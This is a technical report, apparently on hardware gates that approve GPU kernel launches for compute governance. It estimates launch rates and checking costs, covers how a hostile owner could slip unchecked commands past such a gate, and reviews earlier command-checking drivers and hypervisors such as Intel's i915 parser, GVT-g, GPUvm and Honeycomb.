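Dynamic parallelism lets a kernel launch other kernels without a graph that lists them. NVIDIA's *CUDA Dynamic Parallelism* calls the launching kernel's grid the parent and the launched grid the child. The parent's code supplies a pointer to the child's function, its arguments, the grid and block sizes, the amount of shared memory, and a stream, which sets the order of launches. NVIDIA's software keeps this information in a pool until the child has finished. The host sets the pool's size beforehand but takes no part in the individual launches.

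The gate can control only whether the parent kernel starts. A parent that always launches the same child is easy to approve, since the approver can examine both. If the parent reads the child's function pointer from memory the owner can write, it might launch any kernel on the GPU or run data as code. The approver would have to reject such a parent or prove that the pointer can only take approved values.

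With dynamic parallelism, a parent kernel does not count as finished until all its children have finished, which helps the gate. If the gate protects the code of the parent and of every possible child until the parent completes, the owner cannot replace a child's code through the link before the children finish.

A simple policy would be to ban dynamic parallelism. NVIDIA's compiler requires a special library to build programs that use it, so an approver can easily spot the ordinary ones. NVIDIA already forbids it in graphs that a kernel can launch and inside conditional nodes. The gate would need to enforce these bans itself.

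### Command parameters taken from GPU memory

The owner can also hide part of an ordinary command from the gate. According to envytools' *FIFO overview*, NVIDIA GPUs since the G80 chip of 2006 can join pieces from several memory areas into one command stream, so a command can take its parameter from memory that an earlier command wrote.

Suppose a pushbuffer segment in host memory ends with the header of a command that sets a launch descriptor's address. The next GPFIFO entry points to a 4-byte segment in GPU memory, where a kernel has just written that command's value. The header and the value's location cross the link, but the value does not. The gate can detect that a launch is coming but not which descriptor it will use. Reading the value in advance would not help if the kernel could still change it before the GPU used it.

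The gate can refuse every GPFIFO entry that points to memory a kernel can write. This stops kernels from supplying commands the gate hasn't checked, but it also breaks legitimate programs, such as those that set a grid size from an earlier kernel's result. A more permissive gate could accept kernel-written values only for grid sizes, and require the launched kernel to work safely at any size. It should never accept them for code or descriptor addresses.

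### Kernels that run a whole model

A persistent kernel stays on the GPU and keeps taking new work. A megakernel is a persistent kernel that combines many of a model's operations in one program. According to *ForgeMegakernel*, a language model normally needs several hundred kernels for each decode step, in which it produces the next token (a word or part of one). A megakernel does the whole step within one launch.

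*MPK* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a compiler that turns a PyTorch model into a megakernel. It divides the model into tasks, each small enough for one of the GPU's multiprocessors. On an H100, 128 multiprocessors carry out tasks and the other four schedule them. Each task has a 352-byte description of its inputs, outputs and settings, and the task queues are in GPU memory. Between steps, the kernel removes finished requests and admits new ones, which the CPU does in vLLM and SGLang.

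In the megakernel tests, each request produced 1,024 tokens. A conventional system that runs several hundred kernels per token would launch several hundred thousand kernels per request, while the megakernel needs one launch. *Eliminating Hidden Serialization in Multi-Node Megakernel Communication* (2026) describes systems that use the same approach across servers, with each GPU running one persistent kernel that the host launches once.

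The megakernel's code and the model's weights pass through the gate on their way to the GPU, followed by the launch and then mostly requests and results. The gate can check the code's digest, but what the kernel computes also depends on the task descriptions, which are data. An owner could change them to make the same approved code carry out a different calculation.

The remedy is to treat the task descriptions like a CUDA graph, taking a digest at upload and protecting them from later changes. This suits MPK, which fixes the tasks and their dependencies during compilation. It prepares a task graph for each of several batch sizes and selects one at run time, so the approver can examine them all. MPK's code is public, which makes its task format easier to study than NVIDIA's graph format. However, the queues must remain writable, so the approver must ensure that a corrupted queue cannot make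 the kernel run an unapproved task.

*AutoMegaKernel* (2026) shows what an automatic check might look like. It compiles a whole model into one persistent kernel and validates the schedule before running it, so an invalid schedule is rejected instead of freezing the GPU. The check is meant to catch mistakes, but an approver would also have to establish which computation a valid schedule performs.

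An approver should probably never approve a megakernel that accepts arbitrary new task lists while it runs. Doing so is like approving an interpreter, which runs whatever programs it receives, so one digest would cover an unlimited number of workloads. The approver could require fixed task lists and a kernel that ends after a set number of steps, so that any further work needs a new decision at the gate.

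A gate could also ban megakernels altogether, but the evidence on how much this would slow models down is mixed. Cheng and colleagues report that MPK ran models 1.0 to 1.7 times as fast as vLLM and SGLang. But in *Understanding GPU Megakernels*, Qiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt two other megakernels as separate kernels on an H100, using the original code for each operation and letting each kernel start its preparations before the previous one had finished. The separate kernels were 5.7% faster per decode step than one of the megakernels and about as fast as the other. *One Megakernel is Not Enough* (2026) found that the best number of megakernels ranges from zero to four, depending on the model and the batch size.

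Some of the advantage therefore comes from overlapping work, which separate kernels can also do, rather than from using a single launch. But a ban would bring back several hundred kernels per token, and the gate would have to check each one as it arrives unless it could approve them together as a graph.

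## What does checking every launch cost?

Checking launches can slow a computer down in two ways. If the gate handles fewer launches per second than the host sends, launches queue up. Even a gate that keeps up delays each launch.

### Throughput and delay

If r launches arrive per second, each check takes t seconds, and k checkers work in parallel, the gate keeps up only if r × t is below k. At 50,000 launches per second and 10 microseconds per check, r × t is 0.5, so one checker is enough. At 40 microseconds per check, r × t is 2, so the gate needs three checkers.

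Adding checkers raises throughput, but each launch still waits for its own check. Extra checkers also help less within a single channel, because the gate has to decode the commands one after another to tell headers from values. Only the later steps, such as looking up the code address, can run in parallel.

A gate close to its limit adds further delay, because launches queue when several arrive at once. If launches arrive at random and a single checker spends the same time t on each, queueing theory gives an average wait of u × t / (2 × (1 − u)) before a check begins, where r is the launch rate and u = r × t is the share of time the checker is busy. The average wait is half a check time when the checker is 50% busy and 4.5 check times when it is 90% busy. Programs often send launches in tighter bursts than the formula assumes, so real waits can be longer.

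Whether the delay slows the program depends on how much work is queued on the GPU. When kernels run long enough, the CPU gets ahead of the GPU and the queued kernels hide the launch time (Vellaisamy, Turner and colleagues, 2025, *Characterizing and Optimizing LLM Inference Workloads on CPU-GPU Coupled Architectures*). A gate that adds 5 microseconds doesn't slow the program if the GPU has 100 microseconds of work waiting, but it leaves the GPU idle for those 5 microseconds if the queue is empty.

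Even then, the delay need not add up over many launches. If the gate can accept the second launch while still checking the first, it delays the whole stream by 5 microseconds once. The delay recurs only when the host waits for a result before sending more work, because the queue is then empty. A simple text-generation loop waits this way once per token. The total delay is far longer if the host has to wait for the gate to finish checking each launch before sending the next.

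### Measured launch rates

In *TaxBreak*, Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) counted the kernels that small language models launch on an H100 in eager mode, in which PyTorch launches every kernel separately. Llama-3.2-1B launched 850 kernels in 22 milliseconds while processing a 512-token prompt (prefill). OLMoE-1B/7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses a similar number of parameters per token, launched 13,741 in 260.5 milliseconds. In a separate test of text generation, Llama launched about 848 kernels per token and OLMoE about 9,305.

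| Workload | What the rate counts | Rate per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B prefill, eager mode | Kernel launches by the host | 39,000 per second |
| OLMoE-1B/7B prefill, eager mode | Kernel launches by the host | 53,000 per second |
| Qwen-2.5-7B text generation, one CUDA graph per token | Graph launches by the host | 85 per second |
| Training on a cluster of over 10,000 GPUs | Kernels executed | 170–1,700 per second |

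The first two rates are close because the CPU limits both, even though one model launched 16 times as many kernels. In eager mode, PyTorch prepares launches on a single CPU thread. For GPT-2, a small, older model, *TaxBreak* reports about 13.7 microseconds of CPU time per kernel, which caps one thread at about 73,000 launches per second. Several programs sharing a GPU could exceed that rate, and so could an owner who writes commands by hand.

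The third rate comes from *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026), which reports 11.78 milliseconds per token on an H100 when a single graph covered the whole step. The *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech model that ran 1,429 kernels per step under CUDA graphs before its developers cut the number to 1,278. A gate that approves whole graphs would make one decision per graph launch instead of more than a thousand.

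*ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recorded between 10,000 and 100,000 kernel events per GPU per minute during training at Tencent. These events are kernel executions, including any inside graphs, so the host may have sent fewer launches.

How much graphs reduce the number of launches in training depends on the model. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), one graph can cover a full training pass if every operation has a fixed size. In mixture-of-experts models, the number of tokens sent to each expert can vary, so Megatron Core puts only the fixed-size parts of each layer in graphs. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) describes a way to remove much of this limit by reserving a fixed amount of memory for the varying number of tokens. But *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that graphs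 caused problems because Olmo-core keeps several batches in progress at once, while a graph needs its data at fixed addresses. A gate therefore has to be fast enough for training runs that still launch many kernels one by one.

### The flexHEG estimate of ten kernels a second

In their flexHEG report, Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that an accelerator processes 10 kernels per second and that 1 KB is enough to describe each one. They use these numbers to work out how much data a guarantee processor would have to store if it kept a record of everything a whole cluster did. The training rates from *ARGUS* are 17 to 170 times higher, and the eager-mode rate for OLMoE is 5,300 times higher. With 1 KB per kernel, the log grows as follows:

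| Kernels per second per accelerator | Log for one accelerator | Log for 100,000 accelerators | Log for 1 million accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (flexHEG estimate) | 10 KB/s | 1 GB/s | 10 GB/s |
| 170 (training, low) | 170 KB/s | 17 GB/s | 170 GB/s |
| 1,700 (training, high) | 1.7 MB/s | 170 GB/s | 1.7 TB/s |
| 53,000 (eager-mode prefill) | 53 MB/s | 5.3 TB/s | 53 TB/s |

Petrie and Aarne considered 10 GB/s too much for a solid-state drive and concluded that large clusters would have to divide up the analysis. The higher rates strengthen that conclusion and extend it to smaller clusters. Purely local logs would also need a lot of storage, since one accelerator running 1,700 kernels per second would produce about 147 GB of logs per day.

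The log could use shorter records because programs repeat the same kernels. OLMoE's 93,053 launches over ten tokens used 222 different kernel names. If the log stored each kernel's description once and then 32 bytes per launch, the 147 GB would shrink to about 4.7 GB. Zhou and colleagues compress much further, from 10 MB to 2.7 KB per GPU per training step, by keeping only counts and typical durations. That is enough for their purpose, finding slow hardware, but it discards the order of the kernels, which an auditor would need to detect composition attacks.

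A gate that only blocks launches does not need a permanent log, but higher launch rates still leave it less time for each check.

### The price of each check

Suppose one gate guards four GPUs that each receive 50,000 launches per second. A single checker then has to handle 200,000 launches per second, which leaves 5 microseconds for each. Suppose also that the gate's circuits run at 250 MHz, so one clock cycle takes 4 nanoseconds. The times below are estimated from how each algorithm works, not measured on a finished gate.

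Yan and colleagues counted 340 bytes of commands for a one-kernel graph, which can serve as an estimate for an ordinary launch. A parser that reads one 4-byte word per cycle needs 85 cycles, or 0.34 microseconds at 250 MHz.

**Table lookups.** The gate translates the addresses of the launch descriptor and the code, with up to five page-table lookups each. It then looks up the approved kernel and the limits on its arguments, which brings the total to at most 12 lookups. If each one goes to a memory chip outside the gate and takes 0.1 microseconds, together they take up to 1.2 microseconds. Caching recent results on the gate's own chip would make most lookups much faster.

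**MACs.** A MAC would let the gate store approved command segments in the host's memory and detect any change when it reads them back. AES-GCM, a common method that encrypts data and computes a MAC, works on 16-byte blocks. A circuit that accepts one block per cycle and needs 30 more cycles to finish would take about 0.2 microseconds for 340 bytes. Software would be slower. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 75 basic operations per byte for AES-GCM, so a simple processor performing a billion operations per second would need about 25 microseconds, five times the budget.

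To compute a digest, SHA-256 processes data in 64-byte blocks, with 64 rounds per block. A circuit that completes one round per cycle at 250 MHz therefore hashes about 250 MB per second. Hashing a 256-byte launch descriptor takes 1.3 microseconds, and hashing an 8 KiB kernel takes 33 microseconds.

Checking a 256-bit elliptic-curve signature takes roughly 4,000 multiplications of 256-bit numbers. At 20 cycles each, they take 320 microseconds.

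| Check | Time in microseconds | Share of the 5-microsecond budget | When to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse 340 bytes of commands | 0.34 | 7% | Every launch |
| 12 table lookups | 1.2 | 24% | Every launch |
| MAC over 340 bytes | 0.2 | 4% | Every launch |
| Digest of a launch descriptor | 1.3 | 26% | Every launch, if necessary |
| Digest of an 8 KiB kernel | 33 | 660% | Once per load |
| Public-key signature | 320 | 6,400% | Once per module or graph |
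| Digests of a module with 50 such kernels | 1,650 | 33,000% | Once per load |

Parsing, lookups and a MAC together take about 1.75 microseconds. The checker is busy 35% of the time at that rate, and by the queueing formula a launch spends an average of 2.2 microseconds at the gate. Adding a digest of the descriptor raises the check to 3 microseconds and the average time at the gate to 5.4 microseconds. The digest adds 1.3 microseconds of work but more than 3 microseconds of delay, because the checker has less spare capacity to absorb bursts.

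More hardware could bring the slower checks within the throughput limit. At 200,000 launches per second, seven digest engines could hash an 8 KiB kernel for each launch, and 65 signature engines could check a signature for each. But every launch would still be delayed, by 33 microseconds for a digest or 320 for a signature, and the gate would have to read 1.6 GB of code per second back from GPU memory. Repeating the checks would gain nothing if the code was already protected against changes. Checking the 50-kernel module and its signature once takes about 2 milliseconds, or 2 nanoseconds per launch when spread over a million launches (five seconds of work at this rate).

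Hashing the descriptors for a 2,000-kernel graph, at 256 bytes each, takes about 2 milliseconds, and looking up the addresses they contain takes additional time. The gate has time to do both only when the graph is uploaded.

A hostile owner could send launches much faster than 200,000 per second. Yan and colleagues' timings imply that NVIDIA's driver writes graph commands at up to about 450 MiB per second under CUDA 13.0, which would be almost 1.4 million submissions per second at 340 bytes each. The gate does not have to keep up with that rate, because it can hold launches back. But it needs a separate queue for each channel, or one program could delay every other program on the four GPUs.

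### Memory for verdicts and commands

A record of approved kernels takes little memory. In the *TaxBreak* tests, each model used between 76 and 223 different kernel names. At 48 bytes per kernel, as in the 50-kernel example, 223 kernels would take about 11 KB, and 10,000 would take less than half a megabyte. Either record fits in memory inside the gate's chip.

Storing verdicts on complete launches, including their arguments, takes more memory. A million such verdicts at 64 bytes each would fill 64 MB. They would also be less useful, because a change to one pointer would require a new entry. The gate would do better to store its verdict on the code and check the arguments at each launch.

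The memory needed for waiting commands depends on how long the gate has to keep them. Each launch has 340 bytes of commands and a 256-byte descriptor, so at 200,000 launches per second, about 119 MB pass through the gate every second. The gate holds 1.2 MB if the GPU finishes with each launch's data after 10 milliseconds, and 119 MB if the host runs one second ahead of the GPU.

The copies of the GPU page tables are likely to be larger than either, at 10 to 160 MB per H100 depending on the page size, or 40 to 640 MB for four GPUs. A gate with one or two gigabytes of ordinary memory could therefore hold all of this if it limited how much each channel could leave waiting.

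### Delay from the link hardware

The gate adds delay even when it checks nothing, because every packet has to pass through another device. How much depends on what the device does with the packet:

- A retimer cleans up the electrical signal without interpreting packets. It adds perhaps tens of nanoseconds.
- A PCIe switch reads the packet's header to decide where to send it, and can start forwarding before the rest has arrived. It adds roughly 100 nanoseconds.
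- A bridge built from an FPGA receives the packet on one PCIe connection, processes it in programmable logic and sends it out on another. A plausible figure is 500 nanoseconds in each direction.

These are rough planning figures, and an actual design would need measurements. A gate cannot be as fast as a retimer, because it has to receive a whole command before releasing any of it. A custom chip could approach the delay of a switch, though an early prototype would probably use an FPGA.

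On Yan and colleagues' A40, a launch waits for three link crossings in sequence. The host's writes count as one crossing because they can follow one another closely, so the gate delays them together. The GPU's request for the commands is the second, and the reply is the third. If the GPU also has to read GP_PUT from host memory, that request and reply bring the total to five.

With the FPGA bridge, three crossings add 1.5 microseconds and five add 2.5. *TaxBreak* reports that an empty kernel on an H100 starts about 4.7 microseconds after the program calls for it. Vellaisamy, Turner and colleagues measured 2.3 to 2.8 microseconds on three other systems. The bridge alone could therefore double the shortest launch times. AMD GPUs generally have much higher launch delays than NVIDIA's, according to *Evaluating Application Characteristics for GPU Portability Layer Selection* (2026), so the bridge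 would lengthen AMD launches by a smaller proportion.

The gate can recover some of this time by fetching and checking the commands as soon as the GPFIFO entry arrives, so its copy is ready when the GPU requests them. This saves the most time when the driver submits many commands at once and the check can overlap with the rest of the submission.

### Which workloads suffer most

The gate's delay is most noticeable when kernels are short and few requests run together. In tests of two text-analysis models, Vellaisamy, Turner and colleagues found that launch overhead dominated up to a batch size of about 8 on systems with an A100 or H100. On the GH200, which combines an H100-class GPU with NVIDIA's own CPU, it dominated up to about 32. With larger batches, kernels began to queue on the GPU, which would hide the gate's delay.

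Mixture-of-experts models are exposed to launch delays over a wider range of batch sizes. When Qwen1.5-MoE generated text from 512-token prompts on an H200, the GPU was idle 81.5% of the time with one request and 73.3% with 16, according to *TaxBreak*. With some of these models, the CPU also has to wait for the GPU to count the tokens for each expert, so the queue can empty many times in a single pass.

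Whether the host waits for each check matters more than exactly how long the check takes. If each check took 5 microseconds and the host waited for every verdict, Llama-3.2-1B's 850 prefill launches would take an extra 4.3 milliseconds, making the prompt 19% slower. OLMoE's 13,741 launches would take an extra 69 milliseconds, or 26%. If the gate instead accepts new launches while it checks earlier ones, the same delay adds about 5 microseconds to the whole prompt, as long as the program never stops to wait for a result. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers might tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary use, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with strong political support. A gate that makes the host wait would exceed the first two limits for both models and the third for OLMoE.

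Banning CUDA graphs would also slow programs down. On an H100, Chen found that generating a token for a single user took 14.83 milliseconds without graphs and 11.78 with them, so a ban would make each token take 26% longer, even before adding the time the gate spends on checks. On the L4, a much slower GPU, graphs made a difference of only 2.8%, because the GPU spent most of its time reading the model's weights. A ban would therefore slow generation most on the fast chips that a gate is meant to guard.

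Even services that use graphs launch some kernels separately. *CoRun* (2026) explains that these services commonly use graphs to generate text but not to process prompts, whose lengths vary too much. A gate for such a service has to handle bursts of individual launches whenever new prompts arrive.

When several GPUs work on one model, the slowest gate delays them all. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) shows that when a CPU sends work late, GPUs spend more time waiting for each other to exchange data. Common monitoring tools count this waiting as activity, so an operator might not realise that one gate was holding up the GPUs.

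### Cache misses and false refusals

A miss occurs when the gate has no verdict on a kernel and has to do the full check. For an 8 KiB kernel with its own signature, the full check takes about 353 microseconds, on top of the usual 1.75. With a single checker, the average time per launch stays within 5 microseconds only if fewer than about 0.9% of launches miss.

Programs should usually stay below that limit. Llama-3.2-1B used 77 kernel names in 8,475 launches, so if each name stands for one kernel, 0.9% of launches were the first for their kernel. That is right at the limit, but the run covered only ten tokens. Over a thousand tokens, the share would fall to about 0.01%. The misses would still cluster at the start, so a separate engine should handle them while launches of known kernels continue.

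New kernels can also appear in the middle of a run. Zhou and colleagues describe a training job on about 4,000 GPUs in which one step stalled because the software was compiling a new version of an attention kernel. An operation that normally took 95 to 160 milliseconds took 6,303, and GPUs that depended on the result had to wait. A gate's 0.35-millisecond delay would hardly matter by comparison, but waiting for a person to approve the new kernel could take hours. The engineers solved the problem by compiling the expected versions during a warm-up phase and saving them to disk, and an approver could check the kernels then. Services that use CUDA graphs could have their kernels checked at startup, when they normally run the model a few times and capture the graphs, as Liu and colleagues explain.

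A false refusal wastes far more GPU time than a miss if it crashes the job. *BootSeer* (2025) reports that training jobs on more than 100 GPUs typically take 6 to 7 minutes to start, and some take 15 minutes or more. For a job on 10,000 GPUs, a 6.5-minute restart wastes about 1,080 GPU-hours, plus any work done since the last checkpoint.

Large jobs also give the gates many chances to make a mistake. If 10,000 GPUs each receive 1,700 launches per second, the gates make 17 million decisions per second. At that rate, one random false refusal per trillion decisions would stop the job about every 16 hours. In practice, the errors would probably be less random. A gate that follows fixed rules treats identical launches the same way, so most mistakes should show up in the first few minutes. The dangerous mistakes would come from rare inputs and from timing, such as a page-table change just as a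 launch arrives.

The gate could reduce the damage by holding a doubtful launch instead of rejecting it. Holding up 10,000 GPUs for one minute wastes about 167 GPU-hours, much less than a restart would. The delay would give the gate time to reread its tables and repeat the check, or to ask an approver who can respond within minutes.

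## What have drivers and hypervisors that check GPU commands shown?

Most of the check times above are estimates, but software has checked GPU commands for more than a decade. Some drivers check commands to protect the operating system from ordinary programs. Some hypervisors, which run several virtual machines on one computer, check them so that the machines can share a GPU safely. A few of these systems have measured overheads, and all have gaps that a gate's designers can learn from.

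### Intel's batch-buffer parser

Linux controls many Intel GPUs through a driver called i915. A program gives the driver its commands in a batch buffer, the equivalent of a pushbuffer segment. On some older Intel GPUs, the hardware inspects every batch from an ordinary program and replaces risky commands with ones that do nothing. This is too strict for parts of OpenGL, a graphics programming interface, which have legitimate reasons to access certain GPU registers. Volkin, the Intel engineer credited with the driver's software parser, explains in the source code that the parser checks such commands itself and then submits the batch as "secure". This switches off the hardware's inspection, so the hardware no longer catches the parser's mistakes.

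The parser rejects commands that only the driver should use and commands that access privileged memory. It compares register accesses with a list of allowed registers. For two registers on the 2013 Haswell generation, it also checks the value, which must be written in the command itself. It rejects commands that load either register from memory or another register, because it cannot check a value that the GPU will fetch later. A gate would need the same rule for descriptor addresses.

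Most other commands pass unchecked because, as Volkin notes, only a small share of the GPU's commands need checking. The parser's tables leave out the rest, and the parser uses the length encoded in each command to skip to the next one. Commands with unusual lengths still need table entries so that the parser can find the command that follows. One of these is GPGPU_WALKER, which starts a compute kernel. The parser lets it through without checking which kernel it starts, because the parser is meant to protect the operating system and other programs, and the choice of kernel does not matter for that purpose.

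Unlike a default-deny rule, the parser allows any dangerous command that its designers overlook. Published vulnerabilities in the driver's command checking show that gaps occur, even though Intel designed the GPU and anyone can read the parser's code. The designers of a gate for NVIDIA GPUs would have less information and should expect to overlook more.

The i915 driver also had to solve the time-of-check problem, so it copies the batch before checking it, and the GPU executes the copy. But a batch can contain a jump, which could lead the GPU back to the unchecked original or into the middle of a command. The parser therefore changes the jump's target to the matching place in the copy, and accepts the target only if it is the start of a command the parser has already processed. It records these starting points with one bit for every 4-byte word, so a 256 KiB batch needs an 8 KiB map.

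Newer Intel GPUs rely less on the parser. On Gen9 (2015), the driver uses it only for the copy engine, which is marked "unsafe without parser" in a code comment. With the Gen9 table, the parser checks register accesses, and the hardware provides the remaining protection. If the parser cannot start, the driver reports an error instead of running the copy engine unguarded. The Linux kernel documentation's *Memory Management and Command Submission* lists a function that returns the parser's version number, so programs can adapt to what the installed parser allows. A gate could publish the version of its rules in the same way, so that software could avoid sending forbidden commands instead of crashing when they are refused.

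### Broadcom's command and shader checks

Older models of the Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, have a Broadcom GPU called the VC4. It can access all of the computer's memory, with no page tables in between to confine it. According to Linux kernel documentation's *drm/vc4 Broadcom VC4 Graphics Driver*, a program with free use of the GPU could overwrite system memory by drawing to it as if it were the screen, or read private data by treating it as an image. The driver has to prevent both in software. It handles three kinds of input differently:

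- **Binner command lists** tell the GPU which shapes to draw. The driver accepts only commands on an allowed list and checks that every address lies within a buffer that belongs to the job. It writes the approved commands to a separate copy for the GPU. The program refers to its buffers indirectly, and the driver fills in the real addresses as it writes the copy.
- **Render command lists** load and store parts of the finished image. The driver writes these itself. The documentation gives the reason: checking a program's own list is "hard to get right" and takes a lot of CPU time, while the number of valid lists is fairly low.
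- **Shaders** are the programs that the GPU runs to draw an image. The driver checks each shader's memory accesses once, when the program creates it. After that, nobody can change the shader, because the driver refuses to map its memory into a program or let the GPU draw over it.

The driver decodes one kind of input, rewrites another and caches the result of checking a third. Its designers chose rewriting where the input had few valid forms. This supports having a gate build the GPU's copy commands and simple kernel launches itself. It gives less support for rewriting CUDA graphs, which can take far more forms.

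The VC4 driver had an easier task than a gate because it does not support general compute programs. Even so, Broadcom's next design moved the protection into hardware. Linux kernel documentation's *drm/v3d Broadcom V3D Graphics Driver* explains that version 3.3 of the GPU added a memory management unit, which translates the GPU's addresses and can confine a program to its own pages. As with Intel's Gen9, better hardware reduced what the software had to check, but the designer of a separate gate cannot make such changes to the chip.

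### Sharing a GPU between virtual machines

A hypervisor that shares a GPU has to keep each virtual machine out of the others' memory. Intel's gVirt, later renamed GVT-g, uses mediated pass-through, in which virtual machines access the performance-critical parts of the GPU directly and the hypervisor intercepts access to the rest. Project ACRN's *GVT-g high-level design* describes the key as choosing the right policy for each GPU resource. If the hypervisor cannot divide a critical resource, the virtual machines take turns, and the hypervisor saves and restores the GPU's state between turns.

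gVirt scans a virtual machine's commands for forbidden accesses before the GPU runs them. It copies or write-protects the command buffers so that the virtual machine cannot change them after the scan. It also maintains shadow page tables, the hypervisor's own versions of each virtual machine's page tables. The GPU uses the shadow tables, so an entry that the hypervisor has not approved has no effect.

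*Boosting GPU Virtualization Performance with Hybrid Shadow Page Tables* (2015) found that keeping the shadow tables up to date slowed gVirt when programs changed their page tables often, because gVirt had to intervene repeatedly. The paper's remedy combines strict tracking with a relaxed mode that intercepts far fewer updates. It ran up to 13 times as fast as gVirt and reached up to 85% of native speed when converting video with several threads.

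Like gVirt, a gate has to follow page-table changes. Each time gVirt intercepts an update, the CPU has to stop the virtual machine and switch to the hypervisor. A gate would avoid that switch because it receives updates as ordinary traffic and can process them while the host keeps running.

*GPUvm* (Suzuki, Kato and colleagues, 2014) gives each virtual machine a virtual GPU with its own share of a real NVIDIA GPU's channels, and intercepts the MMIO traffic to that virtual GPU. It confines each machine with shadow page tables instead of checking every command. The addresses in the commands pass through those tables, so the confinement holds whatever the commands do. This also means GPUvm has no control over which kernels run.

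To detect changes to a virtual machine's page tables, the hypervisor rescanned the entire tables each time the driver flushed the GPU's cache of address translations. It could not rely on faults from missing entries, because the GPU could not resume its work after one. Suzuki and colleagues then reduced the overhead by postponing the scan until the channel was about to run, so that one scan covered several changes, and by letting harmless MMIO traffic go straight to the GPU.

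A third version, called para-virtualization, required a modified driver. Instead of changing page tables and leaving the hypervisor to discover it, this driver asked the hypervisor to make the changes, with several requests in one call. Suzuki and colleagues compared the versions using a short test program on a Quadro 6000, an NVIDIA workstation card:

| Version | How the hypervisor learns of page-table changes | Time relative to native |
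|---|---|---|
| No virtualization | Not needed | 1 |
| Modified driver | The driver requests each change | 2.08 |
| Unmodified driver, optimized | One scan when a channel becomes active | 40.1 |
| Unmodified driver, basic | A full scan after every cache clear | 275 |

A short program is close to the worst case, since a longer one would spread the same setup overhead over more work. The card is also several generations old. The ranking is still informative because it shows that the largest improvement came from having the driver report its changes, not from scanning more efficiently. With four or eight virtual machines, the unmodified version's overhead became large because the GPU's resources stayed locked during each scan.

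A gate could use the same arrangement even if the owner is hostile. It would block all direct writes to the GPU's page tables and accept only requests for changes, which it would check and carry out itself. A false request would gain the owner nothing, because the gate would apply exactly what it had checked. This would require a modified driver, which NVIDIA or the gate's designers would have to maintain.

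### Why vendors let programs submit work directly

Intercepting every submission takes time, and some uses don't require it. One is fair scheduling, which stops a single program from monopolizing the GPU. Suzuki and colleagues showed that with two common scheduling methods, a long-running task occupied the GPU while a shorter one waited. They list Disengaged Scheduling, which Menychtas, Shen and Scott published in 2014, among the alternatives that GPUvm could adopt.

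Menychtas, Shen and Scott addressed a problem that a gate on GPU commands also faces. Programs ring the doorbell themselves, so the operating system can catch a submission only by blocking access to the doorbell and handling the resulting fault. Doing this for every submission slows programs that submit many short pieces of work. The team's scheduler therefore takes control only briefly, at intervals, to measure how much GPU time each program uses and decide which programs may have direct access until the next interval.

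Inspecting at intervals suits scheduling because the operating system can correct unfairness afterwards, by making a program that has used more than its share wait. Admission can't be corrected afterwards, because a forbidden kernel that starts between two inspections has already run. Inspecting at intervals could still help with recording, where a sample of launches may be enough to deter cheating.

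Another reason Microsoft gives for direct submission is that a driver in a virtual machine can send work to the GPU without first sending a message to the host system. This removes the step at which a hypervisor could have inspected the work. Direct submission is also spreading beyond Windows and NVIDIA. The Linux kernel's *GPU Driver Documentation* now has a chapter on user mode queues for AMD GPUs, alongside the one on Intel's batch-buffer parsing.

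Under the older model, Windows submitted all work itself and received a signal when each piece finished, so it always knew whether an engine was busy. With direct submission, Windows loses that knowledge as well as its view of the commands. Instead, it checks at intervals tied to a two-second timeout whether the engine is making progress, and relies on the GPU's driver to report certain changes sooner. To tell Windows that a queue has work pending, the user-space driver writes a number to an agreed place in memory just before it submits. Microsoft calls it essential that drivers do this in the right order, but an owner with a modified driver could write the wrong number.

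Windows keeps some coarse controls, such as suspending a program's queues. The program can still add commands to a suspended queue, but the GPU does not run them until Windows lifts the suspension. Approving individual kernels requires restoring the inspection that direct submission removed.

### Checking kernels when they load

The nearest software equivalent to an admission gate is the system described in *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which lets programs from owners who distrust one another share an AMD GPU. Each program runs in a virtual machine protected by a TEE in the CPU. A security monitor inside that machine controls the launch queue, so the program cannot submit work directly. A second monitor sits between the GPU and its driver. It checks the driver's MMIO traffic and tracks which program owns each page of GPU memory.

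When a program loads a kernel, a validator analyses the machine code. If the kernel passes, the monitor copies it to a part of GPU memory that no program's kernels can modify. The validator proves three things:

- The kernel never reads a register before something has set its value.
- Every memory access stays within a region where the kernel has permission for it.
- The kernel starts at its proper entry point, and every branch leads to a valid instruction.

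The second proof depends on the kernel's arguments, which are unknown at load time. The validator therefore uses preconditions, which the monitor checks at each launch. Mai and colleagues give the example of a kernel that fills an array using 128 blocks of 256 threads. Each thread writes one 4-byte number, so the kernel writes at most 131,072 bytes. If the array starts at least 131,076 bytes below the top of the program's private region, every write falls inside that region. The validator derives the address formula from the machine code, and at launch the monitor only compares the array's start with the limit.

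The block size in this example comes from the launch packet in memory, so a kernel that could change the packet would invalidate the proof. Honeycomb prevents this by keeping the packet and the arguments in memory that kernels can read but not write.

### What Honeycomb costs

Analysing a kernel takes far longer than computing its digest. Analysing the 73 kernels of NanoGPT, a small program for training language models, took 162 milliseconds, or about 2.2 milliseconds each. The slowest of the 149 kernels that Mai and colleagues tested took about 30 milliseconds. The analysis happens only once per load, so the delay hardly matters for a training job that runs for days.

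For a matrix multiplication, the monitor checked the arguments against 41 limits in about 0.04 microseconds. But each launch took about 8 microseconds longer than on ordinary Linux, and an empty kernel took 25.06 microseconds instead of 13.15. Almost all of the delay therefore came from passing the launch to the monitor and back, not from checking the arguments. The delay holds up the CPU thread that sends the launches, so it recurs with every launch, as it would with a gate that made the host wait for a decision on each one.

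Whole programs ran between 11% faster and 27% slower under Honeycomb, but the checks contributed little to either extreme. Honeycomb uses its own, simpler driver, which made some programs faster but handled large memory copies badly, and the slowest program had to load an 8 MB image. The language model BERT ran 2% slower and NanoGPT training ran at full speed, because both spend most of their time in large matrix multiplications. The launch delay had a larger effect on ResNet, an image classifier with many short kernels.

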